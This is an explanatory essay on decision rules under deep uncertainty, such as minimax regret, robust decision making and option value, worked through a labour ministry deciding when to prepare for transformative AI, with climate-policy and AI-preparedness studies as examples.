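Regret here means an amount rather than an emotion. The minimax regret rule is to choose the act whose greatest regret is smallest.

If AI arrives early, preparing is best, and a ministry that waited falls short of that by 80. If AI arrives late, waiting is best, and a ministry that prepared falls short by 10.

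| Act | Regret in Early | Regret in Late | Greatest regret by state | Greatest regret over the advisers' priors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 80 | 0 | 80 | 35 |
| Prepare | 0 | 10 | 10 | 5.5 |

The last column compares expected payoffs under the same prior, with *p*, the chance of early AI, between 0.05 and 0.5. At 0.5, preparing is better by 35. At 0.05, waiting is better by 5.5. The ministry prepares on either version of the rule. (A variant averages the regrets in the two states under each prior, which gives 40 and 9.5 and the same choice.)

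With only two acts, if the priors disagree and *p* runs from *l* to *h*, the greatest regret is 90*h* − 10 for Wait and 10 − 90*l* for Prepare, so the ministry prepares when the midpoint of the range is above 1/9. The advisers' midpoint is 0.275. Adding a sceptic who puts *p* at zero would lower it only to 0.25, so the ministry would still prepare. Under Bewley's rule, by contrast, a ministry that is already waiting continues to wait if even one adviser puts *p* below 1/9.

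Nothing in the calculation refers to the current policy, so minimax regret passes the relabelling test.

### Why background payoffs cancel

Suppose the world brings an extra payoff *k*(*s*) in each state, whatever the ministry does. The regret of an act *a* becomes:

(highest *u*(*d*, *s*) + *k*(*s*)) − (*u*(*a*, *s*) + *k*(*s*))

= highest *u*(*d*, *s*) − *u*(*a*, *s*)

This equals the original regret. Under any prior, the expected value of *k* cancels in the same way. The reversal that occurred under maxmin therefore cannot occur here, and the optimistic and pessimistic ministers now make the same choice.

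Evidence also has the same effect for both ministers. Under minimax regret, the ministry stops preparing once it sees evidence about 3.8 times as likely under Late as under Early, whatever benefits early AI would bring. If its probability range stays at 0 to 1 regardless of the evidence, it will always prepare, because the regret is 80 if it wrongly fails to prepare and 10 if it prepares unnecessarily. That fails the evidence test, but the choice the ministry is stuck with still depends on the sizes of the two regrets.

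Planners value the cancellation because it removes costs that are hard to estimate and irrelevant to the decision. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) gives the example of deciding how much electricity generation Britain should build when nobody knows whether homes will switch to hydrogen heating or to heat pumps. The cost of hydrogen pipes has nothing to do with power stations, yet it would help determine the choice under a worst-case rule, whereas it cancels out when planners compare regrets.

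They also compared the two rules on random problems with three options and two equally likely scenarios, drawing each loss at random between 0 and 1. The average loss was 0.343 under the worst-case rule and 0.329 under minimax regret. Choosing the option with the lowest average loss each time, which requires knowing that the scenarios are equally likely, gave 0.325. Minimax regret therefore did almost as well here without using the probabilities, though it would presumably do worse if one scenario were much more likely than the other.

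### The price: options that nobody takes

Suppose the ministry could instead spend the money on retraining people for office jobs. *Retrain* is in effect a bet that transformative AI will arrive late. The results are very good if those jobs last and disastrous if AI soon does them.

| Act | Payoff in Early | Payoff in Late | Regret in Early | Regret in Late | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
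| Wait | −100 | 0 | 80 | 90 | 90 |
| Prepare | −20 | −10 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Retrain | −200 | 90 | 180 | 0 | 180 |

Retrain has by far the greatest regret, so the ministry rejects it. But the ministry now waits instead of preparing. Preparing still saves 80 in Early and wastes 10 in Late, but Retrain raises the standard of comparison in Late, which adds 90 to the regret of both original acts. Each now has its greatest regret in Late, where waiting is better by 10.

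Over the advisers' range of priors, the ministry would instead choose Retrain, which has the highest expected payoff whenever *p* is below about 36% and a greatest regret of only 40, against 80.5 for Wait and 86 for Prepare. The problem returns if Retrain is a worse bet, with payoffs of −300 in Early and 50 in Late. The greatest regrets would then be 37.5 for Wait, 43 for Prepare and 110 for Retrain, and the ministry would choose Wait because Retrain was available, even though it would not choose Retrain itself.

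Minimax regret thus violates the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, the principle that adding or removing an option you wouldn't choose should not affect your choice among the rest. Removing an option can also break a tie. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) gives the example of Ida, who finds three of her four moves equally good. When one of the three becomes unavailable, she strictly prefers one of the remaining two. This cannot happen under maxmin, because each act's score depends only on its own payoffs.

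Comparing options in pairs doesn't help, because the resulting preferences can form a cycle. For example, three policies might have payoffs of (0, 1, 3), (1, 3, 0) and (3, 0, 1) across three states. When only the first two are compared, the first has a maximum regret of 2 and the second has 3, so the first is better. The same calculation ranks the second above the third, and the third above the first.

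Anderson and Zachary warn that people can exploit this weakness when a planner chooses among projects that firms propose. A company that wanted the ministry not to act could submit a scheme that would do spectacularly well if AI arrived late, without expecting anyone to approve it.

Such tricks have a limit, because adding an option can't change the choice among the others if, in every state, some existing option is at least as good. *Maximin Safety* (2015) notes that minimax regret is therefore immune to the decoy effect, in which shoppers come to prefer a product because a plainly inferior version of it sits beside it. To shift the ministry's choice, a proposal has to be the best option in some state, and the ministry can ask whether it could carry the proposal out. If it could, then passing up a gain of 90 is a real shortcoming of both waiting and preparing, but it is still hard to see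 why this should favour waiting over preparing.

Maxmin and minimax regret each give up a different part of the standard theory of expected payoffs. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) sets out the assumptions behind both rules, using the economist Jörg Stoye's results for regret. Maxmin applies the standard condition on mixtures only to mixtures with constant acts, while minimax regret keeps the full condition but lets a preference between two acts depend on what else is available. Someone who keeps the full condition, does not let preferences depend on the other options, and accepts the other usual assumptions has to act on a single prior.

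### Two kinds of mistake

The economist Charles Manski brought minimax regret into the study of policy choice in a 2004 paper, and it is now the most common approach in theoretical work on the subject, according to *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026). Dominitz and Manski defend it by arguing that an act's greatest regret is the most it can fall short of the best choice in any possible state of the world.

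The rule also applies the same standard to both possible mistakes, changing when one shouldn't and failing to change when one should, whereas medicine often does not. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, describes how researchers usually compare a new treatment with an established one. They start from the hypothesis that the two work equally well and recommend keeping the established treatment unless a trial rejects that hypothesis.

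*Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) calculates the regret from using a conventional hypothesis test to choose between two cancer treatments. Patients with a terminal cancer live one year on average with the established treatment, and would live either four months or five years with a new one. If the new treatment is worse, the test has a 5% chance of wrongly adopting it and shortening life by eight months, so the regret is 0.05 × 2/3, or 1/30 of a year. If the new treatment is better, such tests commonly have a 20% chance of missing it. Patients would then lose four years, so the regret is 0.2 × 4, or 4/5 of a year. Swapping the two error rates would change the regrets to 2/15 and 1/5 of a year, reducing the greatest regret from about ten months to less than three.

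A ministry that wants to give the current policy special protection can still do so openly by multiplying the regret from a mistaken change by some number *K*. Setting *K* at 1 treats both kinds of mistake alike. In the original example, the ministry would wait only if *K* exceeded 8, or about 6.4 if it used the advisers' range. An official who thinks needless preparation is seven times as bad as an equal loss from neglect can state that weight, and others can question it.

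Applying the rule to future evidence raises a further difficulty. Planning a trial by minimax regret gives a guarantee about the procedure's average performance over the samples it might produce. *Producing Policy Recommendations* points out that this guarantee doesn't cover the quality of the recommendation policymakers get from their actual sample. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) gives examples of plans that look odd once the data are in. In one, the plan withholds a new treatment even though the evidence for it passes a conventional test. In others, where far more people received the established treatment than the new one, the plan provides the new treatment even though its estimated effect is negative. A ministry that fixed its response to future evidence in this way might find the response hard to defend once the evidence arrived.

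### Robust Decision Making, step by step

The examples so far have had two states and a few acts, but real policies face many uncertainties at once. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed *Robust Decision Making* (RDM) around 2000 to deal with them. RDM uses a computer to test each plan in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, whereas in traditional scenario planning officials imagine two or three in detail.

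*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2020) illustrates the method with a 2000 study by David Robalino and Lempert on whether governments should subsidise clean technology as well as tax carbon. The analysts begin by setting out the options, the uncertainties, a model that connects them to results, and the measures for judging those results. Robalino and Lempert considered a tax, a subsidy, or both. Their model simulated many people and firms with different preferences, whose energy use affected the economy and so each other's later choices. They knew some quantities well, such as the preindustrial amount of carbon dioxide in the air, but could only place others within a range.

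The next step is to generate futures. There were far too many possible combinations of values to run, so Robalino and Lempert used a search algorithm to pick 1,611 that represented the rest. They measured each option's regret in every future and looked for the conditions under which each did badly. To make the results readable, they let only the five most important quantities vary and fixed the others at their averages. Combining the tax with a subsidy could do better than the tax alone if people's preferences differed and either clean technology became cheaper with scale or people learned about it by adopting it.

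Finally, the analysts search the full range of possible futures for ones that contradict their conclusion. They use what they find to design better options and repeat the process.

The labour ministry could do the same. It would be uncertain about when AI arrives, how many jobs it displaces and how quickly, and whether tax revenue holds up. The simulations would probably show that waiting fails when jobs disappear faster than the ministry can build a new system, and that preparing fails when the disruption is late or so gradual that the old system copes. Officials might respond by designing a *dual-use system* that also speeds up payments in ordinary recessions, an option they would not have found by only ranking the original ones. Suppose it is slightly less effective in an AI crisis but wastes less if none comes, with payoffs of −22 in Early and −6 in Late.

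### How good is good enough?

RDM's developers often stress that the method lays out trade-offs and leaves the choice to officials, but they also recommend a way of choosing, which Mogensen and Thorstad call *robust satisficing*. To satisfice is to accept an option that is good enough without insisting on the best. A robust option is good enough across a wide range of futures or priors.

The result depends heavily on what counts as good enough. The table shows the values of *p* for which each act's expected payoff reaches a given threshold.

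| Threshold | Wait passes | Prepare passes | Dual-use system passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | Up to 0.2 | For every *p* | Up to 0.875 |
| −11.1 | Up to 0.11 | Up to 0.11 | Up to 0.32 |
| −8 | Up to 0.08 | Never | Up to 0.125 |

At a threshold of −20, Prepare passes across the advisers' whole range, while Wait passes across only a third of it. At −8, Prepare never passes, because its outcome is never better than −10. If Wait and Prepare are the only options, the ministry must then wait, even though Wait fails across more than nine tenths of the range. Because the test considers only whether an act passes or fails, it ignores that Wait can miss the threshold by 42, whereas Prepare never misses it by more than 7.

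Strict standards therefore favour waiting here, which may surprise officials who equate high standards with caution. The ranking of the two acts reverses at a threshold of about −11.1, the expected payoff of both at the break-even point. The dual-use system meets the strictest threshold in the table over more of the range than either act, which supports RDM's emphasis on finding new options.

### Does robustness depend on hidden probabilities?

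Philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad ask whether robust satisficing is a defensible rule as well as a useful habit. They find its motivation appealing, because the policy that looks best on someone's best-guess probabilities may be terrible on others that fit the evidence equally well. Many rules for sets of priors, including Levi's rule and alpha-maxmin, seem open to a similar complaint, because they let one or two priors determine the choice. If we care about robustness, we ask how much of the set an act does well on.

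But a range contains infinitely many priors, so saying that an act does well on "most" of them requires a way to weigh them. RDM's developers cite Martin Starr's *domain criterion*, from the 1960s, as an inspiration. It gives every prior equal weight and selects the act that is best under the largest share of them. For the ministry, that act is Prepare, which is best over 86% of the advisers' range.

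Equal weights look much like probabilities. If they are the chances that each prior is right, then the ministry's chance of early AI is the average of the priors, 0.275, and the ministry has a single prior after all. It would be odd to reject a single probability for early AI as more precise than the evidence allows, and then accept a precise probability for every value that probability might have.

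Mogensen and Thorstad reply that weights on a set are probabilities only if exactly one member of the set is correct. Perhaps the whole range of probabilities describes the right state of mind, and no single one is true. They aren't sure how persuasive this is, partly because writers on RDM often call probabilities "unknown", which suggests that there is a right answer to know. The reply also fails when analysts count futures instead of priors, as they more commonly do, because exactly one future will happen.

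They also ask why anyone should look for options that are good enough on many priors rather than options that are best on many, as Starr does. They answer by comparing priors to voters. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a carbon tax combined with a subsidy and 40% prefer the tax alone. If the combined policy comes in two versions and its supporters split evenly between them, the tax alone wins with 40% of the vote to 30% for each version. This doesn't happen when people can vote for every option they find acceptable. Robust satisficing works like this second kind of election, so an analyst can't defeat a policy by dividing it into several versions.

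This advantage disappears if whether an option is "acceptable" depends on which other options are available. RDM usually defines an acceptable result as one with small regret, and a new option can increase the regret of all the others, as Retrain did. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore prefer a fixed threshold. They add that regret is a poor measure of catastrophe. If we learned that a runaway greenhouse effect would make the Earth uninhabitable whatever anyone did, no policy would have any regret, but the outcome would still be a catastrophe.

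A fixed threshold makes the result depend on background payoffs again, a drawback that matters for AI. With benefits of 150 in Early, waiting has an expected payoff of 50*p*, so it meets a threshold of −20 over the whole range, where previously it did so over a third. Prepare also meets the threshold everywhere, so the test no longer separates the two options, even though preparing would still save 80. The ministry has to choose between a standard that depends on rejected options and one that depends on events it can't influence.

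Mogensen and Thorstad do not reach a final verdict. They suggest using robust satisficing only to narrow the list of options, since a ministry that accepts anything good enough might pick an option that is worse than another in every future. They also note that these methods are too new to have much of a track record on decisions whose effects take decades to appear.

### Four places where stasis can enter

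Robust decision making (RDM) should help officials who assume that little will change, because it tests their plans against futures in which a lot does. But the analysis can still be built on the same assumption.

Probabilities can enter a regret analysis through the choice of futures. Suppose analysts simulate 100 futures and compare average regret. If AI arrives early in 11 of them, the average regret is 8.8 for waiting and 8.9 for preparing, so they recommend waiting. If it arrives early in 12, the figures are 9.6 and 8.8, so they recommend preparing. The share of early futures acts as a probability, even though nobody has stated one. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, acknowledge that when scenarios are left unweighted, the mix of scenarios becomes an implicit weighting. In their example, 12 of the 15 US national planning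 scenarios concerned terrorism, which skewed the government's list of needed capabilities.

Minimax regret is less sensitive to how many early futures the collection contains, since one is enough to give Wait a regret of 80. But if the collection contains none, Wait looks perfect. Anderson and Zachary prove that when a decision consists of setting *n* continuous quantities, at most *n* + 1 scenarios determine the result, so a ministry's choice of a single budget depends on at most two. Adding every conceivable future doesn't solve the problem. Dominitz and Manski argue that a list of states that is too short assumes knowledge nobody has, while one that is too long discards knowledge people do have.

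The choice of baseline can also build in the presumption that nothing changes. Analysts sometimes measure losses against current policy instead of the best available act. Wait then never shows a loss, because it is current policy, while Prepare loses 10 in Late. Minimizing the greatest loss therefore automatically favors current policy. A milder form of this bias occurs when a team repairs the existing plan only until it passes, without giving any alternative the same attention.

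Thresholds often come from experience. If the ministry has never lost more than 8 in a five-year period, −8 may seem a reasonable standard, but adopting it excludes the option to prepare before any analysis has been done. This standard is appropriate if the next five years will resemble the last five, and whether they will is the question at issue.

The time horizon matters because the ministry pays for preparation now and benefits later. Ord puts the chance of arrival within five years at about 1 in 5, which implies roughly 8.5% within two years if the chance is the same each year. That is below the break-even point of 11%, so an official who looked only two years ahead would wait even if they accepted Ord's estimate. Mengesha and colleagues report that the UK's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away. Such a short horizon may be sensible for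 allocating emergency supplies, but not for a system that takes years to build.

Analysts can test for each of these problems by changing the assumption and rerunning the comparison. If moving the horizon from two years to five reverses the recommendation, the choice of horizon needs its own justification.

### A faster path in climate policy

Climate economists have done this kind of analysis on a large scale. Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, built 100 models by combining five projections of population, growth and emissions, two models of the climate, two assumptions about when the world could start removing more carbon dioxide than it emits, and five estimates of the economic damage from warming. Researchers don't agree on how likely each of these models is to be right.

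For each of the 100 models, the team calculated the path of emission cuts that would be best if that model were true. They then measured the regret of each path in every model. The path with the smallest maximum regret cuts net emissions to zero by 2050. When the team instead gave every model the same probability, the path with the highest average welfare reached zero nearly thirty years later.

| | Path chosen by minimax regret | All 100 paths |
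|---|---|---|
| Net emissions reach zero | 2050 | 2040 at the earliest; after 2050 for about 80%; after 2100 for 30% |
| Average peak warming across the models | 2.2°C | 2.6°C |
| Range of peak warming | 1.8 to 2.6°C | 1.8 to 5°C |

The minimax regret path cuts emissions quickly because emitting too much leads to far more regret than emitting too little. Emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much led to roughly four times as much regret, on average, as emitting too little by the same amount, and the greatest regret was about fifteen times as high. The worst cases came mostly from models in which warming does lasting harm to economic growth, rather than reducing output one year at a time.

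It is tempting to attribute the whole thirty years to the change of rule, but another result in the same study tells against this. The team also looked for the path with the smallest *average* regret, and it too reaches zero in 2050. Yet with equal weights on the models, average regret ranks paths in exactly the same order as average welfare:

average regret of a path = average welfare of the best path in each model − average welfare of that path

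The first term is the same for every path, so the path with the least average regret is also the one with the highest average welfare. The two methods therefore rank paths identically, yet they gave dates almost thirty years apart, probably because they chose from different sets of paths. The regret-based methods picked from the 100 candidates, each designed for a single model, while the averaging method could construct any path.

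Among the 100 candidates, choosing by greatest regret instead of average regret made the cuts before 2050 slightly faster and started net removal several decades earlier. This is a smaller change in the pace of action than the headline comparison suggests.

Rennels and colleagues discuss other limits of the study. The paths are fixed in advance, so they don't change as people learn more. The models also include little disagreement about the cost of cutting emissions. A higher discount rate, which gives less weight to future welfare, generally led to slower cuts, although the minimax regret path remained strict.

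Minimax regret favoured faster action here because delay was the worse mistake. The same rule would favour waiting if an unprepared labour ministry stood to lose 25 in Early instead of 100, because the greatest regret would then be 5 for waiting and 10 for preparing.

### What has been done for AI

Nobody appears to have published a comparable study of AI policy that tests a set of policies under many models of AI progress. Dominitz and Manski write about AI, but they ask whether it will outdo people at making decisions with missing data, and they doubt that current methods will. Lempert (2025) continues to make the general case for his approach in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, arguing that some transformation of society is inevitable and that relying on predictions in such a period can undermine trust and lead to worse decisions.

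Work applying these methods to AI consists of proposals and one small pilot. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) criticises AI companies' safety policies for concentrating on prevention and neglecting what happens if prevention fails. It recommends testing plans against many futures, as RDM does, but doesn't simulate any itself. It also proposes a public register in which companies, cloud providers and government agencies would file their intended responses to a common set of scenarios, so that an authority could look for gaps and conflicts before a crisis.

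In the August 2026 pilot, Mengesha and colleagues drew up scenarios of four kinds: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, and the use of AI in biological and in cyber attacks. To avoid choosing only the scenarios that came to mind, they varied three features within each kind, such as whether anyone intended the harm, and looked for a scenario to fit every combination. They listed 65 capabilities a government might need, such as containing an AI system already in use. They then rated each capability on whether it would be needed in a given scenario, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, how well it would work, and what harm it might do to others.

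They applied several decision rules to the ratings. Under one, a capability counted if it would help without backfiring, and under another, only if it would change the outcome of the crisis. Most of the rules ranked the capabilities in nearly the same order, with mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries near the top. If that result held up, a government could start preparing before deciding how cautious to be. The exception was the rule about changing the outcome, which mobilising institutions met in only 4% of scenarios and containing a deployed system met in 32%.

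The evidence so far is thin. The team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, none more than twice, and the raters were the researchers themselves. When several scenarios fitted the same combination, they chose the more severe one, and they acknowledge that most of the collection suits a world of rapid AI progress better than a slow one. This tilt toward severity and rapid progress can distort the results as much as presuming stasis would. They treat the rankings as tentative and present them as a demonstration of the method.

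In October 2025, RAND also argued for planning how to respond if people lose control of an AI system, and outlined such a plan. Mengesha and colleagues credit RAND's work with depth on that one threat, but say that planning across a wide range of futures has yet to be applied seriously to AI. Their own pilot concerns what a government should be able to do and deliberately leaves open when it should invest, so the labour ministry couldn't use it to decide whether to build its new system this year.

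A full RDM study of that question would need models of how quickly AI spreads through the economy and how well income support works when it does. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about a software-only singularity, but analysts could include a model from each of them and look for a policy that is acceptable in both. The analysts would still have to estimate what the policy achieves in each model, and there is far less research on that than on when transformative AI will arrive.

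## When waiting for better evidence is justified

The labour ministry in the example could also wait a year, look at the evidence again and then decide. The best argument for waiting is that the evidence may improve and some steps are permanent.

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made the argument in 1974 about developing wild land, and Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates it with two periods. Suppose developing a valley now would yield 5 in the first period. In the second, development will turn out to be worth either 100 or −80, with equal chances, after counting the damage to nature. Developing now therefore has an expected value of 5 + 10 = 15. Waiting and then developing the valley in the second period, whatever happens, has an expected value of 10, so developing now looks better.

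But suppose the true value becomes known before the second period. The owner can then develop in the good case and leave the valley alone in the bad one, which is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50. The gap between 50 and 10 is the *option value* of waiting:

option value = E[max(develop, preserve)] − max(E[develop], E[preserve])

The value of seeing new evidence before choosing is never negative, because someone who has seen it can still make the choice they would have made without it. This value also doesn't depend on the person disliking risk.

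Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed a similar idea for business in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. A firm that waits to see whether the price of its product rises or falls can avoid building a factory that would lose money. Fisher proves that the two option values are formally the same, and stresses that waiting has value only if the decision-maker learns by doing so. Arrow and Fisher had assumed that information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. Hanemann (1985) calls this "independent learning" in *Quasi-Option Value*, and it is a substantial assumption in the case of AI.

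### Option value does not follow the status quo

Option value favours whichever act keeps more choices open, so it passes the relabelling test. It can look like status quo bias when the valley's owner waits, because waiting also keeps the status quo. But if bulldozers are already clearing the valley, the inertia assumption would let them continue while the priors conflict, whereas option value counts in favour of stopping them, because nobody can put the old forest back.

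People can still apply this reasoning to only one side of a decision. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Regulatory real options* applies Dixit and Pindyck's reasoning to regulation. Governments rarely repeal rules, so a new rule resembles an investment that a firm can't recover, which is a reason to learn more before regulating. That is a fair point, but letting a technology spread can also be permanent. OECD guidance on cost-benefit analysis notes that both the benefits at stake and the costs of a policy may be irreversible. For example, a fishing fleet has few other uses once someone has paid for it.

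The labour ministry can't recover the 10 it spends if it builds the system, or the building time it loses if it waits.

### What a warning is worth

Suppose that if AI is going to arrive early, a warning will come in time with probability *w*. The ministry can then build an emergency version of the system, which cuts its loss from 100 to 30. This is still worse than the loss of 20 it would have had by preparing now. The expected payoffs are:

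E(Wait) = −(100 − 70*w*) × *p*

E(Prepare) = −10 − 10*p*

Preparing now is better if *p* exceeds 10/(90 − 70*w*).

| Chance of a timely warning | Expected loss from waiting if AI comes early | Preparing now pays if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.11 |
| 0.25 | 82.5 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 65 | 0.18 |
| 0.75 | 47.5 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 30 | 0.5 |

With Ord's figure of *p* = 0.2, an even chance of a warning raises the expected payoff of waiting from −20 to −13. Preparing is still slightly better, at −12. Waiting becomes the better choice once the chance of a warning, *w*, exceeds 0.57.

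Waiting is at least as good as preparing under every prior in the advisers' range of 0.05 to 0.5 only if a warning is certain (*w* = 1). Under maxmin, preparing is better at any *w* below 1. Under minimax regret with the same priors, waiting is better when *w* exceeds about 0.77. So someone can have a good case for waiting without assuming that nothing will change, but it depends on a claim about *w* that they ought to defend.

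The possibility of false warnings weakens the case for waiting. If there is a 20% chance, when AI is going to arrive late, of a false alarm that makes the ministry waste 10, the break-even point at *w* = 0.5 falls from 18% to 15%. On the other hand, the emergency system might be better than one built today, because the ministry would know more about the jobs at risk. That would reduce the loss of 30 and strengthen the case for waiting.

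*w* is the chance of a warning *given* that AI arrives early, and an early arrival may well be sudden, for example if AI research starts to accelerate itself as Kokotajlo expects. Someone who imagines AI advancing gradually over decades will probably overestimate how much notice they would get in the cases where they need it.

### Who would see the warning, and how much time would be left?

Sarma and colleagues suggest two observations that should make governments reconsider plans based on long timelines. One is that AI systems can complete several-week software projects on their own. The other is that AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research.

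They would also match each policy to its own kind of evidence. Governments should take security measures when a system demonstrates a dangerous capability, even if nobody has released it yet. They should support research whatever the timelines. They can adjust help for workers as employment, wages and productivity change, but the proposal adds that they have to build the systems for delivering this help in advance, because better unemployment insurance, retraining and portable benefits take years of legislation and administration.

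AI companies can best see how far AI has automated their own research. Sarma and colleagues think outsiders would estimate this much less reliably from indirect signs. They expect companies to hesitate to share the figures because this might help competitors, attract regulators or harm their reputations. They suggest that the industry or governments arrange for companies to share them jointly. Annual assessments would be too slow if transformative AI came in the late 2020s.

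Even a visible sign may not lead to action. RAND's study warns against treating indicators as "trip wires" that set off an automatic response. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and mastered tests designed to stay difficult for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute what they mean once they are crossed, and the right response depends on the circumstances. The warning is sensible, but if crossing a threshold only starts a discussion, that discussion uses up some of the remaining time.

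For the ministry to benefit, a sign has to appear early enough, officials have to learn of it, ministers have to believe it, and the emergency system has to be ready in time. If each step has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, *w* is 0.41 and preparing now is the better choice if *p* exceeds 16%. If each has a 90% chance, *w* is 0.66 and the threshold is 23%. A ministry that accepts Ord's 20% would prepare in the first case and wait in the second. The choice could easily depend on how well the government handles warnings, which officials can study without forecasting AI.

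In November 2026, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, the kind of sign that RAND recommends watching for. After seeing the estimate, Lifland and colleagues expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If they are right, a ministry that waited for the estimate before acting would have had about a year before such a researcher arrived. Mass unemployment might follow only some years later, but a new benefits system also takes years to set up.

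### The costs of acting too early

People often argue that preparing too early does less harm than preparing too late, and Sarma and colleagues describe both cases. If AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments are unprepared, the results could include dangerous systems without safeguards and chaotic regulation. If it arrives in 2050, a government that started preparing in the 2020s will have paid early for technical experts and ways to evaluate AI, which are useful anyway.

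However, money spent on speculative scenarios can't go to present problems. Premature rules may favour large companies that can afford to comply, obstruct open-source developers, and prevent people from using current AI for defence. These harms are easy to overlook because they are spread out and nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued. The argument from asymmetry can also justify almost any expense if mentioning a possible catastrophe is enough. The ministry's table avoids this problem by putting a number on both acting too early and acting too late, though the number for acting too early is probably easier to set too low.

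The table leaves out the harm of lost credibility. Ord observed in Forethought that people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened. He expected some of this in 2027, because many news outlets had reported *AI 2027* as a sharp prediction rather than the illustrative scenario it was meant to be. If transformative AI takes much longer to arrive, the people who warned about it may be ignored when it matters.

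Suppose that the ministry loses another 10 in credibility if it prepares and AI comes late. The break-even point then rises from 11% to 20% if there is no chance of a warning, and from 18% to 31% if *w* = 0.5. So a ministry could accept Ord's timeline and still have good reason to wait.

Early rules may also fit the wrong technology. Ord points out that large language models did not exist nine years before he wrote, so rules drafted then would have been about something else. He also gives the example of export controls on chips, which may look wise if AI arrives soon but may have backfired by 2035 by pushing China to build its own chip industry.

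RAND favors investments that would be useful on any timeline, such as expertise and the ability to evaluate AI systems, over bets on a particular technical design. The dual-use system from the last section is an example, since it also speeds up payments in ordinary recessions. With an even chance of a warning, building it is worthwhile if *p* exceeds about 12%, compared with 18% for the original system. But a list of such investments can become an excuse for avoiding harder choices. Sarma and colleagues also admit that many of the preparations they describe wouldn't be ready in time on the shortest credible timelines.

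### Planning for early and late arrival together

Ord criticises two mistakes he considers common in policy. The first is to pick whichever credible date is most convenient. He compares this to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because the experts consider that outcome credible too. The second is to wait until the uncertainty is resolved. Ord expects the uncertainty to last until transformative AI is almost here, when only crude, hurried measures will be left.

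In the terms used above, he thinks *w* is low. The November revisions suggest that evidence can change forecasts substantially before transformative AI arrives. We may therefore learn more by waiting than he implies, though the new evidence won't help if it comes too late to use.

His own advice is to hedge, which means giving early arrival somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify, because we are least prepared for it. He thinks governments, universities and civil society do too little of this. He is less sure about people who already work on the dangers of AI, and suspects that some of them are betting on early arrival. A hedge limits the damage if AI comes early and keeps losses tolerable if it comes late, while a bet on early arrival may leave people with nothing useful if AI comes late.

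For this reason Ord also defends projects that take years to pay off, such as writing a book, training researchers or founding a field of study. A book takes about five years to have much effect. If there is a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI arrives first, the book keeps roughly 80% of its expected value. Ord used to think there was no time to write another book, and now believes he gave that argument too much weight. He guesses that people whose best option takes five to ten years should stay with it about half the time, since a person's best option is often several times better than their second best.

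The 80% depends on Ord's timeline. If the chance of arrival within five years were 50%, the book would keep only half its value. Ord also accepts that work on AI safety is more neglected now than it will be later, which makes immediate work more valuable. His examples of slow projects that paid off include Giving What We Can, a charity he co-founded in 2009, which has grown to more than 10,000 members. A fair estimate would also count the slow projects that failed. Still, his argument doesn't support waiting, because a ten-year project has to start now to be finished in ten years.

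### Waiting when the odds are unknown

The option value calculations above used known probabilities. When the odds are unknown, whether people who dislike ambiguity wait longer depends on what they are waiting for.

*Search under the Knightian Uncertainty* (Nishimura and Ozaki, 2001) studies an unemployed worker who gets a series of job offers. If wages become riskier, with a wider spread around the same average, the worker holds out for a higher wage, because she can turn down the bad offers and still benefit from the good ones. If she becomes less confident about what the spread is, she settles for a lower wage and stops searching sooner. *An Experimental Test of a Search Model under Knightian Uncertainty* (Asano, Okudaira and Sasaki, 2011) found that people in a laboratory also searched for less time when they didn't know the distribution of possible rewards.

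Nishimura and Ozaki (2002), in *Irreversible Investment and Knightian Uncertainty*, consider a firm that can make an investment it can't undo. More risk raises the value of this opportunity, while more ambiguity lowers it, and a firm that dislikes ambiguity tends to wait. A job seeker who dislikes ambiguity tends to accept an offer sooner, because taking a job ends the worker's uncertainty, while investing exposes the firm to it.

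A company that is about to release a powerful AI system is like the firm, so ambiguity is a reason for it to wait. The labour ministry is more like the worker, because once it has prepared, its payoff depends much less on when transformative AI arrives. If it dislikes ambiguity, it therefore has a reason to prepare sooner.

Waiting also makes sense only if the ministry will use the new evidence in a way it would approve of today. Under maxmin it may not. For example, the ministry that expected large benefits from early AI began preparing and then cancelled the programme whether or not the AI company stopped publishing, because either piece of news widened its range of probabilities. Such a ministry might prefer not to learn anything, which would defeat the purpose of waiting. This problem doesn't arise for someone who has a single prior, or who follows the unanimity rule and updates every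 prior, although those priors may still disagree afterwards. Some theorists, whom Bastianello and colleagues quote, reply that plans need to be consistent only where ambiguity plays no part. That may be a reasonable view of rationality, but it is a poor basis for a five-year building programme.

### Slowing the technology instead

Society could also wait by adopting AI gradually while learning about its dangers. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have a hidden flaw. If a disaster reveals it, some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back, and the damage is larger the more capable the technology has become.

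Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one will ever come. In the main example, the initial probability that a disaster will ever come is 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average. The probability falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and about 3% after 40. The best policy is to adopt the technology in the least dangerous sectors first and speed up adoption later. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8.

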